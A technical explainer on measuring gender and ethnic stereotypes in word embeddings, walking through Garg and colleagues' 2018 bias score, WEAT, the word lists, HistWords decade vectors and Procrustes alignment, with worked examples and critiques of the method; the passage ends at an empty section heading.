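# Measuring Stereotypes in Text with Word Embeddings: The Garg Method and Its Use to Track Change over Time

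## What are word embeddings, and why do they pick up stereotypes?

A word embedding represents a word as a vector, or list of numbers. A computer program calculates the numbers from a large collection of text, called a corpus, so that words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. For example, the vector for *France* is close to the vectors for *Austria* and *Italy*. The term also refers to the whole set of vectors produced from one corpus. Engineers developed embeddings for software such as web search and machine translation. Social scientists later adopted them because the vectors also partly reflect how writers portray groups of people.

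Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, developed a method for tracking those traces over time. They took nine embeddings, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, and measured whether occupations and adjectives lay closer to words for women or for men, and to Asian, Hispanic or White surnames. They interpreted changes in these measurements as evidence of changing stereotypes in the United States. How well that interpretation holds depends a good deal on what goes into a vector.

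### From neighbouring words to vectors

The idea behind word embeddings dates from the 1950s, when linguists such as Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), illustrates this with the word *ongchoi*. A reader who doesn't know the word, but sees ongchoi described as having leaves, sautéed with garlic and served over rice, will guess that it is a green vegetable like spinach.

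A program can do something similar by counting. It takes a window of, say, four words on either side of every occurrence of a word and tallies what falls inside. Jurafsky and Martin give these counts from Wikipedia:

| | computer | data | result | pie | sugar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 2 | 8 | 9 | 442 | 25 |
| strawberry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 19 |
| digital | 1670 | 1683 | 85 | 5 | 4 |
| information | 3325 | 3982 | 378 | 5 | 13 |

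Each row is already a vector. A full table would have a column for every word in the vocabulary, typically 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most cells would be zero.

Comparing rows takes a little geometry. The length of a vector, written ‖u‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance between two vectors is the length of their difference, ‖u − v‖. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

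cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product, u · v, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

In the table above, *digital* is nearer to *cherry* (a distance of about 2,400) than to *information* (about 2,850), only because *information* has much larger counts. The cosine ignores length and gives more sensible results: 0.996 for *digital* and *information*, 0.02 for *digital* and *cherry*, and 0.97 for *cherry* and *strawberry*. Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by first scaling every vector to length 1. For any two vectors of that length, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so a smaller distance always means a higher cosine and either measure works.

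### SVD, SGNS and GloVe

Raw counts make poor vectors because common words such as *the* dominate them and the rows are very long. Research on stereotypes mostly uses three methods that turn the same information into short vectors, often of 300 numbers.

An SVD embedding starts from the table and reweights it. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, who trained the decade embeddings that Garg and colleagues used, replace each count with a quantity known as positive pointwise mutual information:

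PPMI(w, c) = max( log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ] − α, 0 )

The fraction compares how often word w and neighbour c occur together with how often they would if words were placed at random. A pair that occurs together only as often as chance predicts scores log 1, which is 0. One that occurs together eight times as often scores about 2.1, less a small constant α. Negative values become zero. Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra technique, then finds the 300 new columns that best reproduce the full table. Old columns that rise and fall together, as *computer* and *data* do above, largely merge.

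SGNS, short for skip-gram with negative sampling, skips the table. It is a training method in the word2vec family, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, developed at Google. Every word starts with two vectors of random numbers, one for its role as the central word and one for its role as a neighbour. The program moves through the corpus word by word. For each real pair of neighbours it nudges the two vectors so that their dot product rises; then it draws a few words at random and nudges the vectors so that the dot product with those falls. In symbols, for a central word w, a true neighbour c and k random words n₁ to nₖ, training tries to make this sum as large as possible:

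log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−nₖ · w)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the estimated probability that a pair is genuine. Training pulls the vectors of words with similar neighbours towards the same neighbour vectors, so they become similar even if the words never appear in the same sentence.

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) fits word vectors to counts of how often words occur together. It makes the dot product of two words' vectors, plus a constant for each word, as close as possible to the logarithm of the pair's count. Rare pairs get less weight in the fit, and pairs that never occur get none. GloVe uses logarithms because ratios of counts distinguish words better than the counts themselves. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* is 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas*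 is about twelve times as likely to appear near *steam* as near *ice*, while *water* and *fashion* hardly distinguish the two. A difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the difference between two word vectors captures how the words' contexts differ. This makes embeddings useful for studying stereotypes. *She* and *he* both refer to people and appear in nearly the same contexts, so their vectors lie close together, and the difference between them is a fair summary of how the corpus treats women and men differently.

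The three methods are more alike than they look. As *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) explains, SGNS in effect compresses a table of pointwise mutual information shifted by a constant, and GloVe is closely related to the same table. The methods' only input is which words occur near which others.

### How stereotypes get in

Suppose newspapers use *her* near *nurse* far more often than near *engineer*. *Nurse* then shares neighbouring words with *woman* and *mother*, and training moves its vector towards theirs. The newspapers may have written this way because they assumed nursing was women's work, or because most of the nurses they reported on were women. Both reasons produce the same counts of which words appear together, so training cannot distinguish them.

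Counting word pairs would often get the association backwards. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that the phrase *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, and *female quarterback* many times more frequent than *male quarterback*. Writers mention gender when it is surprising and leave it out when it is expected. From these counts alone, nurses would seem more male than quarterbacks. In an embedding, *nurse* is closer to *female* than to *male*, because its vector draws on all the words that surround it. Bolukbasi and colleagues claim only that embeddings avoid the problem "in some cases", which seems suitably cautious.

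The clearest evidence that word embeddings reflect facts about the world comes from Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They took ready-made GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text and measured how much closer each of 50 occupations was to female words than to male ones. This measure correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the 2015 US labour statistics. For first names used by both men and women, it correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census.

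But the same vectors also held associations with no such factual counterpart. The researchers borrowed word lists from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one category with another. Names typical of European Americans lay nearer to pleasant words such as *love* and *peace* than names typical of African Americans did, with an effect size of 1.41 on a scale with a maximum of 2. That is almost as large as the gap between flowers and insects (1.50). The vectors linked women's names with family and men's with careers even more strongly (1.81), though labour statistics could account for part of that result. When the researchers repeated the tests with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, every effect was again statistically significant, so neither GloVe nor that web crawl can be solely responsible.

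### From fault to instrument

Computer scientists first treated these stereotypes as a defect. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined a popular set of word2vec vectors trained on Google News and complained that earlier papers had not recognised "how blatantly sexist the embeddings are". Adding and subtracting word vectors can solve analogies, so that *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*. The same arithmetic paired *man* with *computer programmer* and *woman* with *homemaker*, which gave their paper its title. To see how common such results were, they had a program generate 150 analogies for the pair *she* and *he* and showed each one to ten US crowd workers. Of these analogies, 29 were judged stereotyped by at least five workers.

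The analogies that made the paper famous are a crude measure of stereotypes, because the procedure looks only for pairs of different words. It could never have completed "man is to *computer programmer* as woman is to" with *computer programmer*. The same paper has a sturdier result that doesn't rely on analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues placed occupations along the line from *he* to *she*, and the positions correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was. The positions in the Google News vectors also correlated at 0.81 with those in a set of GloVe vectors trained on web text.

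Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) worried about how embeddings would be used. They imagined a search engine that uses an embedding to rank the web pages of computer science students. If two pages differ only in the names *John* and *Mary*, and the embedding places *John* closer to computing terms, John's page ranks higher. To fix this, they found the direction in the embedding that best captures gender and removed it from the vector of every word that should be neutral, which leaves *nurse* equally far from *he* and *she*.

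James Zou was an author of that paper and also of the 2018 study with Garg, which used these associations as evidence. If vectors absorb the associations in their training text, vectors trained on old text should preserve old associations, and removing them would destroy the evidence. Garg and colleagues wrote, "Our aim is not to debias". In *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, an introduction for social psychologists, Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) describe how data scientists try to remove biases from embeddings for use in products, while social scientists study those biases.

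### What "bias" means here

In everyday speech a bias is a fault in someone's judgement. In work on embeddings the term is usually narrower and less damning. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that *nurse* being close to *woman* does not in itself show bias, since *nurse* is also fairly close to *man*, and all three are words for people. They see bias only when the two distances differ, and only in words that do not name a gender by definition. *Brother*, for example, should be closer to *man*. Garg and colleagues define bias even more narrowly. When they call a word biased towards a group, they mean only that their score, the difference between the word's distances to two groups, leans towards that group.

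A bias score of zero means that an occupation is equally distant from the words for women and the words for men, not that the text is fair or accurate. If nine in ten workers in an occupation are women, a text would, in a sense, have to misdescribe the occupation for it to score zero. A score that leans towards women also does not mean that the text disparages women or the occupation. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues use "bias" for any prior information that a system takes from data and "prejudice" for the biases that do harm, and they argue that only knowledge of a society can show which is which. In the version published in *Science*, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) describe the associations they found as morally neutral, problematic or "simply veridical", meaning true to the facts.

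A score also describes a corpus rather than any one person. The Implicit Association Test is given to individual people, whose answers vary. An embedding gives something like an average over everyone who contributed text, weighted by how much they wrote, and people who write a great deal for print or the web are not a representative sample of the population.

### Why social scientists still use an older technology

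SVD, SGNS and GloVe vectors are static, meaning each word has one vector whatever sentence it appears in. The language models behind today's chatbots came later and compute a new, contextual vector each time a word occurs. According to *From sunblock to softblock* (2026), contextual vectors have replaced static ones as the preferred tool for tracking changes in word meaning.

Social scientists still use static vectors partly because they take little computing power to train. Mikolov and colleagues reported that one machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day, so a researcher can train a new embedding from scratch on text from a single period, and it will reflect only that period. RoBERTa, the contextual model in *From sunblock to softblock*, had already been trained on modern books, news and web pages, so the vector it gives a word in a novel from 1910 will partly reflect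 that modern text.

Having one vector per word also makes comparison easy. *From sunblock to softblock* averages each word's contextual vectors into a single one. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, adds that contextual vectors mix meaning with punctuation, capital letters and word position, and that researchers have little basis for choosing which of a model's many layers to measure.

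A static vector blends all the senses of a word. Garg and colleagues had to leave *conductor* out of some analyses because it could mean a person on a train or in front of an orchestra, and *smith* because it is also a common White surname. Static vectors may also become unstable when researchers cut a corpus into narrow slices of time, as *Achieving Semantic Consistency* (2024) warns. Contextual models may do better even with little data. *Comparative Analysis of Static and Contextual Embeddings for Analyzing Semantic Changes* (2024) found that, in a small collection of medieval Latin charters, they identified words with changed meanings more reliably than static vectors did. That study tested only for changes in meaning, though, and a word can keep its meaning while the people it is associated with change.

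## How does the Garg method turn word vectors into a bias score?

Once every word has a single vector, the measurement takes only a few lines of arithmetic. To find out whether *nurse* is closer to women or to men, Garg and colleagues average the vectors of words such as *she* and *mother*, do the same for words such as *he* and *father*, measure the distance from *nurse* to each average, and subtract one distance from the other. Most of the judgement goes into picking the words. Using distances rather than cosines can also matter when the scores come from different decades, though the paper treats this choice as a technicality.

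### The calculation

Garg and colleagues first tidy the vectors by keeping only single words, converting everything to lower case and scaling each vector to length 1, so that (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). Then they draw up two kinds of word list. Group words stand for a social group, while neutral words, such as occupations, do not name a group, so a text could in principle associate them equally with either of the groups being compared.

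For each group, they average the vectors of its words entry by entry, which gives the group vector. They measure the distance from each neutral word to both group vectors and take the difference. The total over the whole list of neutral words is the relative norm distance:

relative norm distance = Σ ( ‖w − v₁‖ − ‖w − v₂‖ )

The sum runs over every neutral word w, where v₁ is the vector of group one and v₂ is the vector of group two. If a word is closer to group two, its first distance is larger than its second, so it adds to the score. A positive score therefore means that the neutral words are, on average, closer to group two, which is women in the paper's charts.

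The published article has an error in one sentence, which describes the score as the distance to women minus the distance to men but gives the meaning of a negative result as closer to men. With that order of subtraction, a negative result would mean closer to women, so readers who want to reuse the method should follow the equation and the charts instead.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the women's words have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the men's words have (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The group vectors are then (0.9, 0.3) for women and (0.3, 0.9) for men. Let *nurse* be (0.96, 0.28) and *engineer* be (0.6, 0.8).

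| | Distance to men | Distance to women | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.91 | 0.06 | +0.84 |
| engineer | 0.32 | 0.58 | −0.27 |

Real scores are much smaller. In the Google News vectors, the occupations in Garg and colleagues' charts score within about 0.15 of zero, and the averages for whole decades are a few hundredths. This is because a word's score can't be larger than the distance between the two group vectors. That distance is 0.85 in the example, so *nurse* is almost as far towards women as a word can go. In a real embedding the women's and men's vectors are close together, so words can't score far from zero.

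The equation adds up the scores of all the neutral words, but the charts show averages. A total grows with the length of the list, so only averages allow a fair comparison between, say, a list of 76 occupations and a list of 28 adjectives.

The order of averaging and measuring distance also affects the score. Garg and colleagues introduce their measure as the average distance between women's words and occupations, but they compute the distance from each occupation to the average of the women's words. In the example, *nurse* is 0.28 and 0.36 away from the two women's words but only 0.06 from their average, because it lies between them. Averaging the distances would give *nurse* a score of 0.60 instead of 0.84.

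Garg and colleagues compare three ethnic groups at once by setting each group against the other two. A word's score for Hispanic surnames, for instance, is its average distance to the White and Asian surname vectors minus its distance to the Hispanic one. A word's three scores always add up to zero, but two of them can be positive. *Mason* is among the ten occupations closest to Hispanic surnames and also among the ten closest to White ones because it is far from the Asian surnames.

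### The word lists

The two gender lists have 20 words each. The men's list consists of *he*, *his*, *him*, *himself*, *man*, *boy* and *male*, the plurals of the last three, and *son*, *father*, *brother*, *uncle* and *nephew* with their plurals. The women's list has the female counterparts, except that the published version has *femen*, apparently a misprint, instead of *females*.

Half the words in each list are family words, so the group vectors represent women and men partly as relatives. *Nieces* has the same weight as *she*, although writers use *she* far more often. Pairing the words should reduce the effect of the family words, because whatever *aunt* and *uncle* have in common brings an occupation closer to both groups by a similar amount and largely cancels out in the subtraction.

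Garg and colleagues use surnames to represent ethnic groups. They started with a breakdown of American surnames by ethnicity published by the news site FiveThirtyEight. For each group, they took the 50 names with the highest share of bearers from that group, among the 5,000 most common surnames in the country, and the 50 names with the most bearers from that group. From these they kept the 20 names that occurred most often, on average, in the historical texts, and they required a minimum number of occurrences in every period. The Hispanic list includes *garcia*, *lopez* and *rivera*, and the White list *harris*, *nelson* and *wright*. The Asian list is mostly Chinese (*wong*, *chen*, *huang*), with a few Korean and South Asian names such as *kim*, *khan* and *singh*.

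Using only frequent names makes the vectors more reliable, but names that are frequent in print often belong to famous people. *Castro* is on the Hispanic list, and in American books after 1959 it must often refer to Fidel Castro. The study also has a Russian list, which Garg and colleagues compiled from various websites. It includes *markov* and *pavlov*, which in English texts often refer to a kind of probability model and an experiment with dogs.

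The neutral words are mainly occupations and adjectives. To get the 76 occupations, Garg and colleagues reduced the job categories of the US census to single words. Chemical engineers and electrical engineers both became *engineer*, and chemists count under both *chemist* and *scientist*. They left out titles that name a gender, such as *fireman* and *mailman*.

Garg and colleagues were less strict with adjectives. Their main list, which comes largely from a published inventory of 638 personality traits, includes *masculine*, *manly*, *maternal* and *paternal*. These words are no more neutral than *fireman*, and they will tend to come near the top of any ranking of adjectives by gender. Shorter lists cover particular themes, with 28 adjectives for competence, 25 for physical appearance and 20 for the way writers describe outsiders. The outsider list includes *monstrous* twice, so the word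 counts double unless the program removes duplicates. Garg and colleagues reran some of their analyses with other lists and got similar results, though the choice of words can matter more than this indicates.

### Why Black Americans are missing

Black and White Americans share too many surnames for this method to tell them apart. When Garg and colleagues applied their procedure to Black Americans, it produced almost the same list of names as for White Americans, and most people with those names were White. They therefore left Black Americans out of the analysis, as they acknowledge. This is still a serious gap in a study of ethnic stereotypes in the twentieth-century United States, because Black Americans were the target of legal segregation for more than half of that century.

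The overlap also affects scores for the remaining groups, Asian and Hispanic Americans. The White list includes *jackson*, *williams*, *johnson* and *robinson*, so the White vector these groups are compared with draws partly on text about Black people with those names.

The word *black* would not work instead, because a static embedding has a single vector for the people and the colour. Caliskan and colleagues used first names typical of African Americans, but even in 840 billion words of web text, 18 of the 50 names on the psychologists' list were too rare to use. Names would be harder to use in historical collections, which are far smaller, and names such as *Lakisha* and *Latoya* came into common use only late in the twentieth century.

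Rarity can also distort the results for the names that remain. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) trained embeddings on tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas and measured how much more pleasant White first names scored than Black ones. Areas with a larger gap tended to have higher average anti-Black bias on the Implicit Association Test (a correlation of 0.23). The relationship nearly disappeared once they accounted for how often people in each area tweeted Black names relative to White ones.

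### The Word Embedding Association Test

Van Loon and colleagues used a score called the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues published a year before Garg's study. Like the Implicit Association Test, it compares how two kinds of things are associated with two opposed categories, so it needs four word lists. Two are target sets, X and Y, such as men's names and women's names, and they must be the same size. The other two are attribute sets, A and B, such as career words and family words.

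For a single target word w, the association is the average cosine with the words in A minus the average cosine with the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The test statistic adds up these associations over X and subtracts the total for Y:

s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

To put different tests on one scale, Caliskan and colleagues also compute an effect size. They take the average association in X minus the average in Y and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, of the associations of all the words in X and Y together:

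effect size = [ mean s(x, A, B) − mean s(y, A, B) ] / standard deviation of s

The two-dimensional example shows where the maximum of 2 comes from. Let X contain only *nurse* and Y only *engineer*, with the women's words as A and the men's words as B. The associations are 0.41 and −0.12, a gap of 0.53. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the gap between them, so the effect size is exactly 2. It would also be 2 if the associations were 0.01 and −0.01, because the effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, regardless of the size of the gap. This makes it a poor gauge of change over time, because it would stay the same if every association in a body of text shrank by half.

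The significance test works by reshuffling. The program pools the words of X and Y, divides them into two equal halves in every possible way and computes the test statistic for each division. The p-value is the share of divisions with a larger statistic than the real one. With eight names a side, there are 12,870 divisions, so a p-value below 0.001 means that fewer than 13 of them beat the real one. (The article describes this as shuffling the attribute words, but the formula shuffles the targets.)

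A small p-value therefore means that the split between these particular words is unlikely to be due to how they happened to be grouped, but the result might not hold in a different sample of text. Caliskan and colleagues stress that the "subjects" in their tests are words, so their effect sizes and p-values do not mean what they would in a study of people. The numbers in different columns of this table of their ten tests are not directly comparable.

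| Target sets | Attribute sets | Effect size in people | Effect size in word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| The same groups, names from a hiring experiment | Pleasant, unpleasant | none | 1.50 |
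| The same groups, names from a hiring experiment | Pleasant, unpleasant (shorter lists) | none | 1.28 |
| Men's names, women's names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

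All ten tests came out in the same direction as in people and were statistically significant, with the weakest result for mathematics and arts (p = 0.018). The two rows without a figure for people use names from an experiment by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent out nearly 5,000 identical résumés and found that applicants with typically White names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. The same names also differ in pleasantness, which fits the idea that associations in language contribute to such decisions, although Caliskan and colleagues did not test any decisions.

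### How the two measures compare

The inner part of WEAT, s(w, A, B), is almost the same as the Garg score. If A holds the women's words and B the men's, it gives the average cosine of *nurse* with the women's words minus its average cosine with the men's words. The Garg score becomes exactly this when cosines replace distances. WEAT then subtracts the result for a second list, which the Garg method does not do.

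Stopping early has practical advantages. WEAT needs a pair of opposed sets, and the opposite of "occupations" or "words for outsiders" is hard to name. The Garg score needs only one list, and because each word has a score of its own, researchers can rank occupations or plot each one against the share of women who do the job. Caliskan and colleagues needed scores for single words too. For their comparison with labour statistics, they took s(w, A, B) and divided it by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the group words, a variant they call the Word Embedding Factual Association Test, or WEFAT. These are the results for the example:

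| | Garg score (distance) | Cosine version | WEFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | +0.84 | +0.41 | +1.49 |
| engineer | −0.27 | −0.12 | −0.76 |

The second subtraction in WEAT cancels anything that affects both lists of neutral words equally. If books mostly mention work in connection with men, for example, all occupations will lie closer to men's words. The average Garg score will show this tilt, but a WEAT that compares scientific jobs with caring jobs will not, because the tilt is the same for both. Historians may well want to measure the tilt, which favors the Garg score, but that score also picks up any distortion that moves all the neutral words together.

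The cancellation in WEAT hides some detail. Suppose women's names have an association of −0.30 with career relative to family, and men's names have an association of −0.10. Both groups lean towards family, but the test result shows only that men's names are more career-like. *ML-EAT* (2024) proposes a multilevel version of the test to show such patterns. The Garg score has a milder form of the same problem. When the score for *lawyer* rises, the word may have moved closer to women, further from men, or both.

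### Distances, cosines and change over time

Garg and colleagues state that the choice between distances and cosines makes no difference. As evidence, they computed both versions for the same neutral words and found correlations between 0.973 and 0.999 in eight comparisons, and above 0.95 in general. These correlations show this for comparisons of words within one embedding but not for comparisons between decades, and a little algebra shows why. The derivation is not in their paper, but it uses only their definitions.

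The squared distance between a neutral word w and a group vector v is

‖w − v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 w·v = 1 + ‖v‖² − 2 w·v

because w has length 1. The group vector is an average, so w·v is the average of the dot products of w with each of the group's words. All those words have length 1 as well, so each dot product is a cosine, and w·v is the word's mean cosine with the group.

The group vector v is shorter than length 1 unless all the word vectors it averages point the same way. The more they differ, the shorter it is. ‖v‖² equals the mean cosine between the group's own words, with each word also paired with itself, so it measures how tightly the group clusters. It is 1 if all the words have the same vector, and 1/20 if there are 20 words and each has a cosine of 0 with every other. In the example, the two women's words have a cosine of 0.8 with each other and 1 with themselves, so ‖v‖² is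 0.9.

The distance therefore depends on how similar the word is to the group and on how tightly the group clusters. Take a word with a mean cosine of 0.6 with each of two groups, where ‖v‖² is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Its distances are

√(1 + 0.9 − 1.2) = 0.84 and √(1 + 0.5 − 1.2) = 0.55

The word scores zero on the cosine version but 0.29 in favour of the second group on the distance version. This happens only because the second group's words are more scattered, so their average lies nearer the centre of the space, where no word is very far away.

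The paper mentions no step that scales the group vectors back to length 1, and adding one would not help. The word's cosines with the rescaled vectors would be 0.63 and 0.85, so the word would still be closer to the scattered group.

Written out in full, the Garg score of a single word is

score = [ 2(w·v₂ − w·v₁) + (‖v₁‖² − ‖v₂‖²) ] / ( ‖w − v₁‖ + ‖w − v₂‖ )

The first term in the square brackets is twice the cosine version and differs from word to word. The second is the difference in tightness between the groups, which is the same for every neutral word. The denominator varies little among words. Within one embedding, the distance score is therefore roughly the cosine score multiplied by one constant, plus another constant.

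Correlation stays the same when every value is multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a fixed amount. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high correlates perfectly with an accurate one. If its error grew by a degree every decade, its readings within any single year would still correlate perfectly with the accurate ones, but over the decades they would show a warming that never happened. Each of Garg and colleagues' eight comparisons uses a single set of vectors, either the Google News vectors or those for the 1990s. The comparisons therefore can't rule out that a fixed offset in the bias scores changed between decades and moved the average score with it.

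A small change in ‖v‖² would be enough to shift the scores. Suppose that in one decade an occupation has a mean cosine of 0.15 with both men's and women's words, and ‖v‖² is 0.5 for both groups, so the occupation scores zero. If ‖v‖² for the men's words rises to 0.55 by the next decade and nothing else changes, the score becomes +0.02, and nearly every other occupation also moves about 0.02 towards women. That is about as much as the change Garg and colleagues' regressions predict over four decades for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, from −0.049 in the 1950s to −0.028 in the 1990s.

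Garg and colleagues measured how scattered each group's words are, although they did so to test the quality of the group vectors. For each group and decade, they calculated the variance of the group's word vectors along each dimension and averaged the results. The sum of these variances over all dimensions equals 1 − ‖v‖², so it directly measures the group's scatter. They report that the average variance stayed relatively steady for every group except the Russian surnames, with perhaps a slight fall as the collections of text grew.

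This is reassuring about large shifts but less so about small ones. In 300-dimensional vectors, a rise of 0.05 in ‖v‖² lowers the average variance by less than 0.0002. The chart's vertical axis runs from 0 to 0.0025, so a drift that small would be easy to overlook.

Only the difference in tightness between the two groups matters, which favours the gender results. The men's and women's lists consist of matching words, so if a growing corpus tightens one cluster, it will probably tighten the other about as much. There is less reason to expect this of surnames. *Johnson* and *Wilson* were common in print throughout the century, whereas *Huang* and *Singh* were much rarer at its start than at its end, and the vectors of rare words are noisier. Recomputing the decade averages with cosines, which removes the tightness term, would show how much of each trend remains.

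## How are embeddings from different decades made and compared?

To follow a bias score over time, researchers usually divide a dated corpus into time slices, train one embedding on each slice and compute the same score in each embedding. The main practical difficulty is that a short slice may contain a word too few times to give it a reliable vector. Separately trained embeddings also have unrelated coordinates, but this does not affect Garg's scores.

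### The HistWords vectors

Garg and colleagues took their decade embeddings from *HistWords*, a free collection by Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky. For English, Hamilton and colleagues trained three separate sets:

| | Google Books, all genres | Google Books, fiction | COHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of text | 850 billion | 75 billion | 410 million |
| Years | 1800–1999 | 1800–1999 | 1810–2009 |
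| Largest possible vocabulary | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Minimum occurrences in a decade | 500 | 500 | 100 |

The Google data cover about 6% of all books ever published, but the mix of books shifts over time. COHA, the Corpus of Historical American English, is about 2,000 times smaller than the full Google set, but its compilers keep the proportions of fiction, magazines, newspapers and non-fiction roughly constant from decade to decade.

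Because of the minimum counts, a word can have a vector in one decade and none in another. In the full Google set, the number of words with vectors grows from about 13,000 in the 1800s to more than 71,000 in the 1990s, according to the supplement to *Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large-scale language*, which uses the same vectors. To compare decades fairly, Garg and colleagues included only occupations that were frequent enough in every decade in their chart of average occupation scores. They also had to drop 70 of the 300 adjectives in a psychological survey.

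### Which corpus did the 2018 study use?

The decade vectors come only from COHA text, according to the notes that accompany Garg's code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces under the title *EmbeddingDynamicStereotypes*. Garg and colleagues' article mistakenly states that the vectors come from "a combined corpus" of Google Books and COHA, but Hamilton and colleagues list no such corpus. In *Simple dynamic word embeddings for mapping perceptions in the public sphere*, Gillani and Levy (2019) give a median of 22 million words per decade, which is consistent with COHA alone.

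The word counts in one chart in Garg's appendix probably come from a corpus larger than COHA, even if the vectors do not. The chart plots how many times, on average, the words on each list occur in a decade, and its axis for neutral words reaches 100,000. The shortest list has 15 adjectives, such as *courteous* and *sly*. For even that list to average 100,000, its words would have to make up about one in twenty of all the words in a COHA decade.

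The correction removes the article's concern that Google Books might include non-American books, while the census figures it uses are American. But it also means that the vectors were trained on far less text than the article implies. *Composition of the Corpus of Historical American English* lists 23 million words for the 1910s and 33 million for the 1990s in the current version of COHA. The 1990s figure includes five million words of film and television scripts that the compilers added in 2021. A surname with the minimum of 100 occurrences in the 1910s appears about once in every 230,000 words. The 2021 update also removed many duplicate texts and corrected wrong dates, including that of a 1950s text filed under 1905. Hamilton and colleagues trained their vectors years earlier, so some of these errors presumably affected them.

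The small size also matters for the choice of training method. Hamilton and colleagues tested whether each method could detect 28 known shifts in meaning, such as *gay* moving towards *homosexual* and away from *happy*. They checked whether the similarity of each pair of words rose or fell as expected, and whether the trend was statistically significant.

| | Right direction | Significant |
|---|---|---|
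| SGNS, Google Books | 100% | 89% |
| SVD, Google Books | 93% | 82% |
| SGNS, COHA | 88% | 50% |
| SVD, COHA | 96% | 63% |

SGNS was the best method on Google Books, but SVD did better on COHA. Garg and colleagues use SGNS vectors throughout their main text, although SGNS was the weaker choice for a corpus of COHA's size. They repeat much of the analysis with SVD vectors in the appendix and report similar results.

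Hamilton and colleagues started each decade's SGNS vectors from the finished vectors of the decade before, rather than from random numbers. Training then updates frequent words more often than rare ones, so a surname that barely clears the minimum may keep some of the previous decade's associations. This makes the series smoother, which helps with sparse text, but a rare word's score may lag behind changes in the text.

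### Why separate embeddings do not line up

SGNS training depends only on dot products between word vectors and neighbour vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the rotated vectors fit the text equally well. Their final orientation depends on random starting values and random sampling during training. SVD has a similar ambiguity, because its columns can change sign or swap places. Only the uncompressed table of word associations lines up across decades without adjustment, because each column belongs to a particular neighbouring word.

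In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, *nurse* had the vector (0.96, 0.28). Suppose the next decade's text is identical, but training happens to rotate all the vectors by 90 degrees, so that *nurse* becomes (−0.28, 0.96). The cosine between its old and new vectors is 0, as if the word had changed its meaning completely, even though the text is the same.

Hamilton and colleagues solve this with a technique called orthogonal Procrustes alignment. Let W₁ and W₂ be the tables of vectors for two successive decades, with one column per word. The technique looks for the matrix Q that makes

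‖Q W₁ − W₂‖

as small as possible, subject to the condition QᵀQ = I. The double bars here mean the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. The condition allows Q to turn or mirror the whole space but not to stretch it, so every cosine within a decade survives. The best Q can be calculated directly: multiply W₂ by the transpose of W₁, use singular value decomposition to write the result as UΣVᵀ, and take Q = UVᵀ.

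After alignment, the distance between a word's vectors in two decades measures how much the word's use has changed. Using this measure, Hamilton and colleagues found that *wanting* moved from near *lacking* and *deficient* in the 1900s to near *wanted* and *wishing* in the 1990s. Living with Machines, in *Diachronic word embeddings from 19th-century newspapers digitised by the British Library (1800-1919)*, provides vectors from 4.2 billion words of British newspapers, with every decade rotated to match the 1910s. The method assumes that the use of most words is stable. If much of the vocabulary shifted together, the best-fitting rotation would hide part of that shift.

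Some researchers avoid alignment by representing each word as a list of its similarities to a fixed set of other words. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) calls these second-order embeddings. A word's similarity to *hospital*, for example, can be compared across decades because it doesn't depend on the underlying coordinates.

### Why the Garg score needs no alignment

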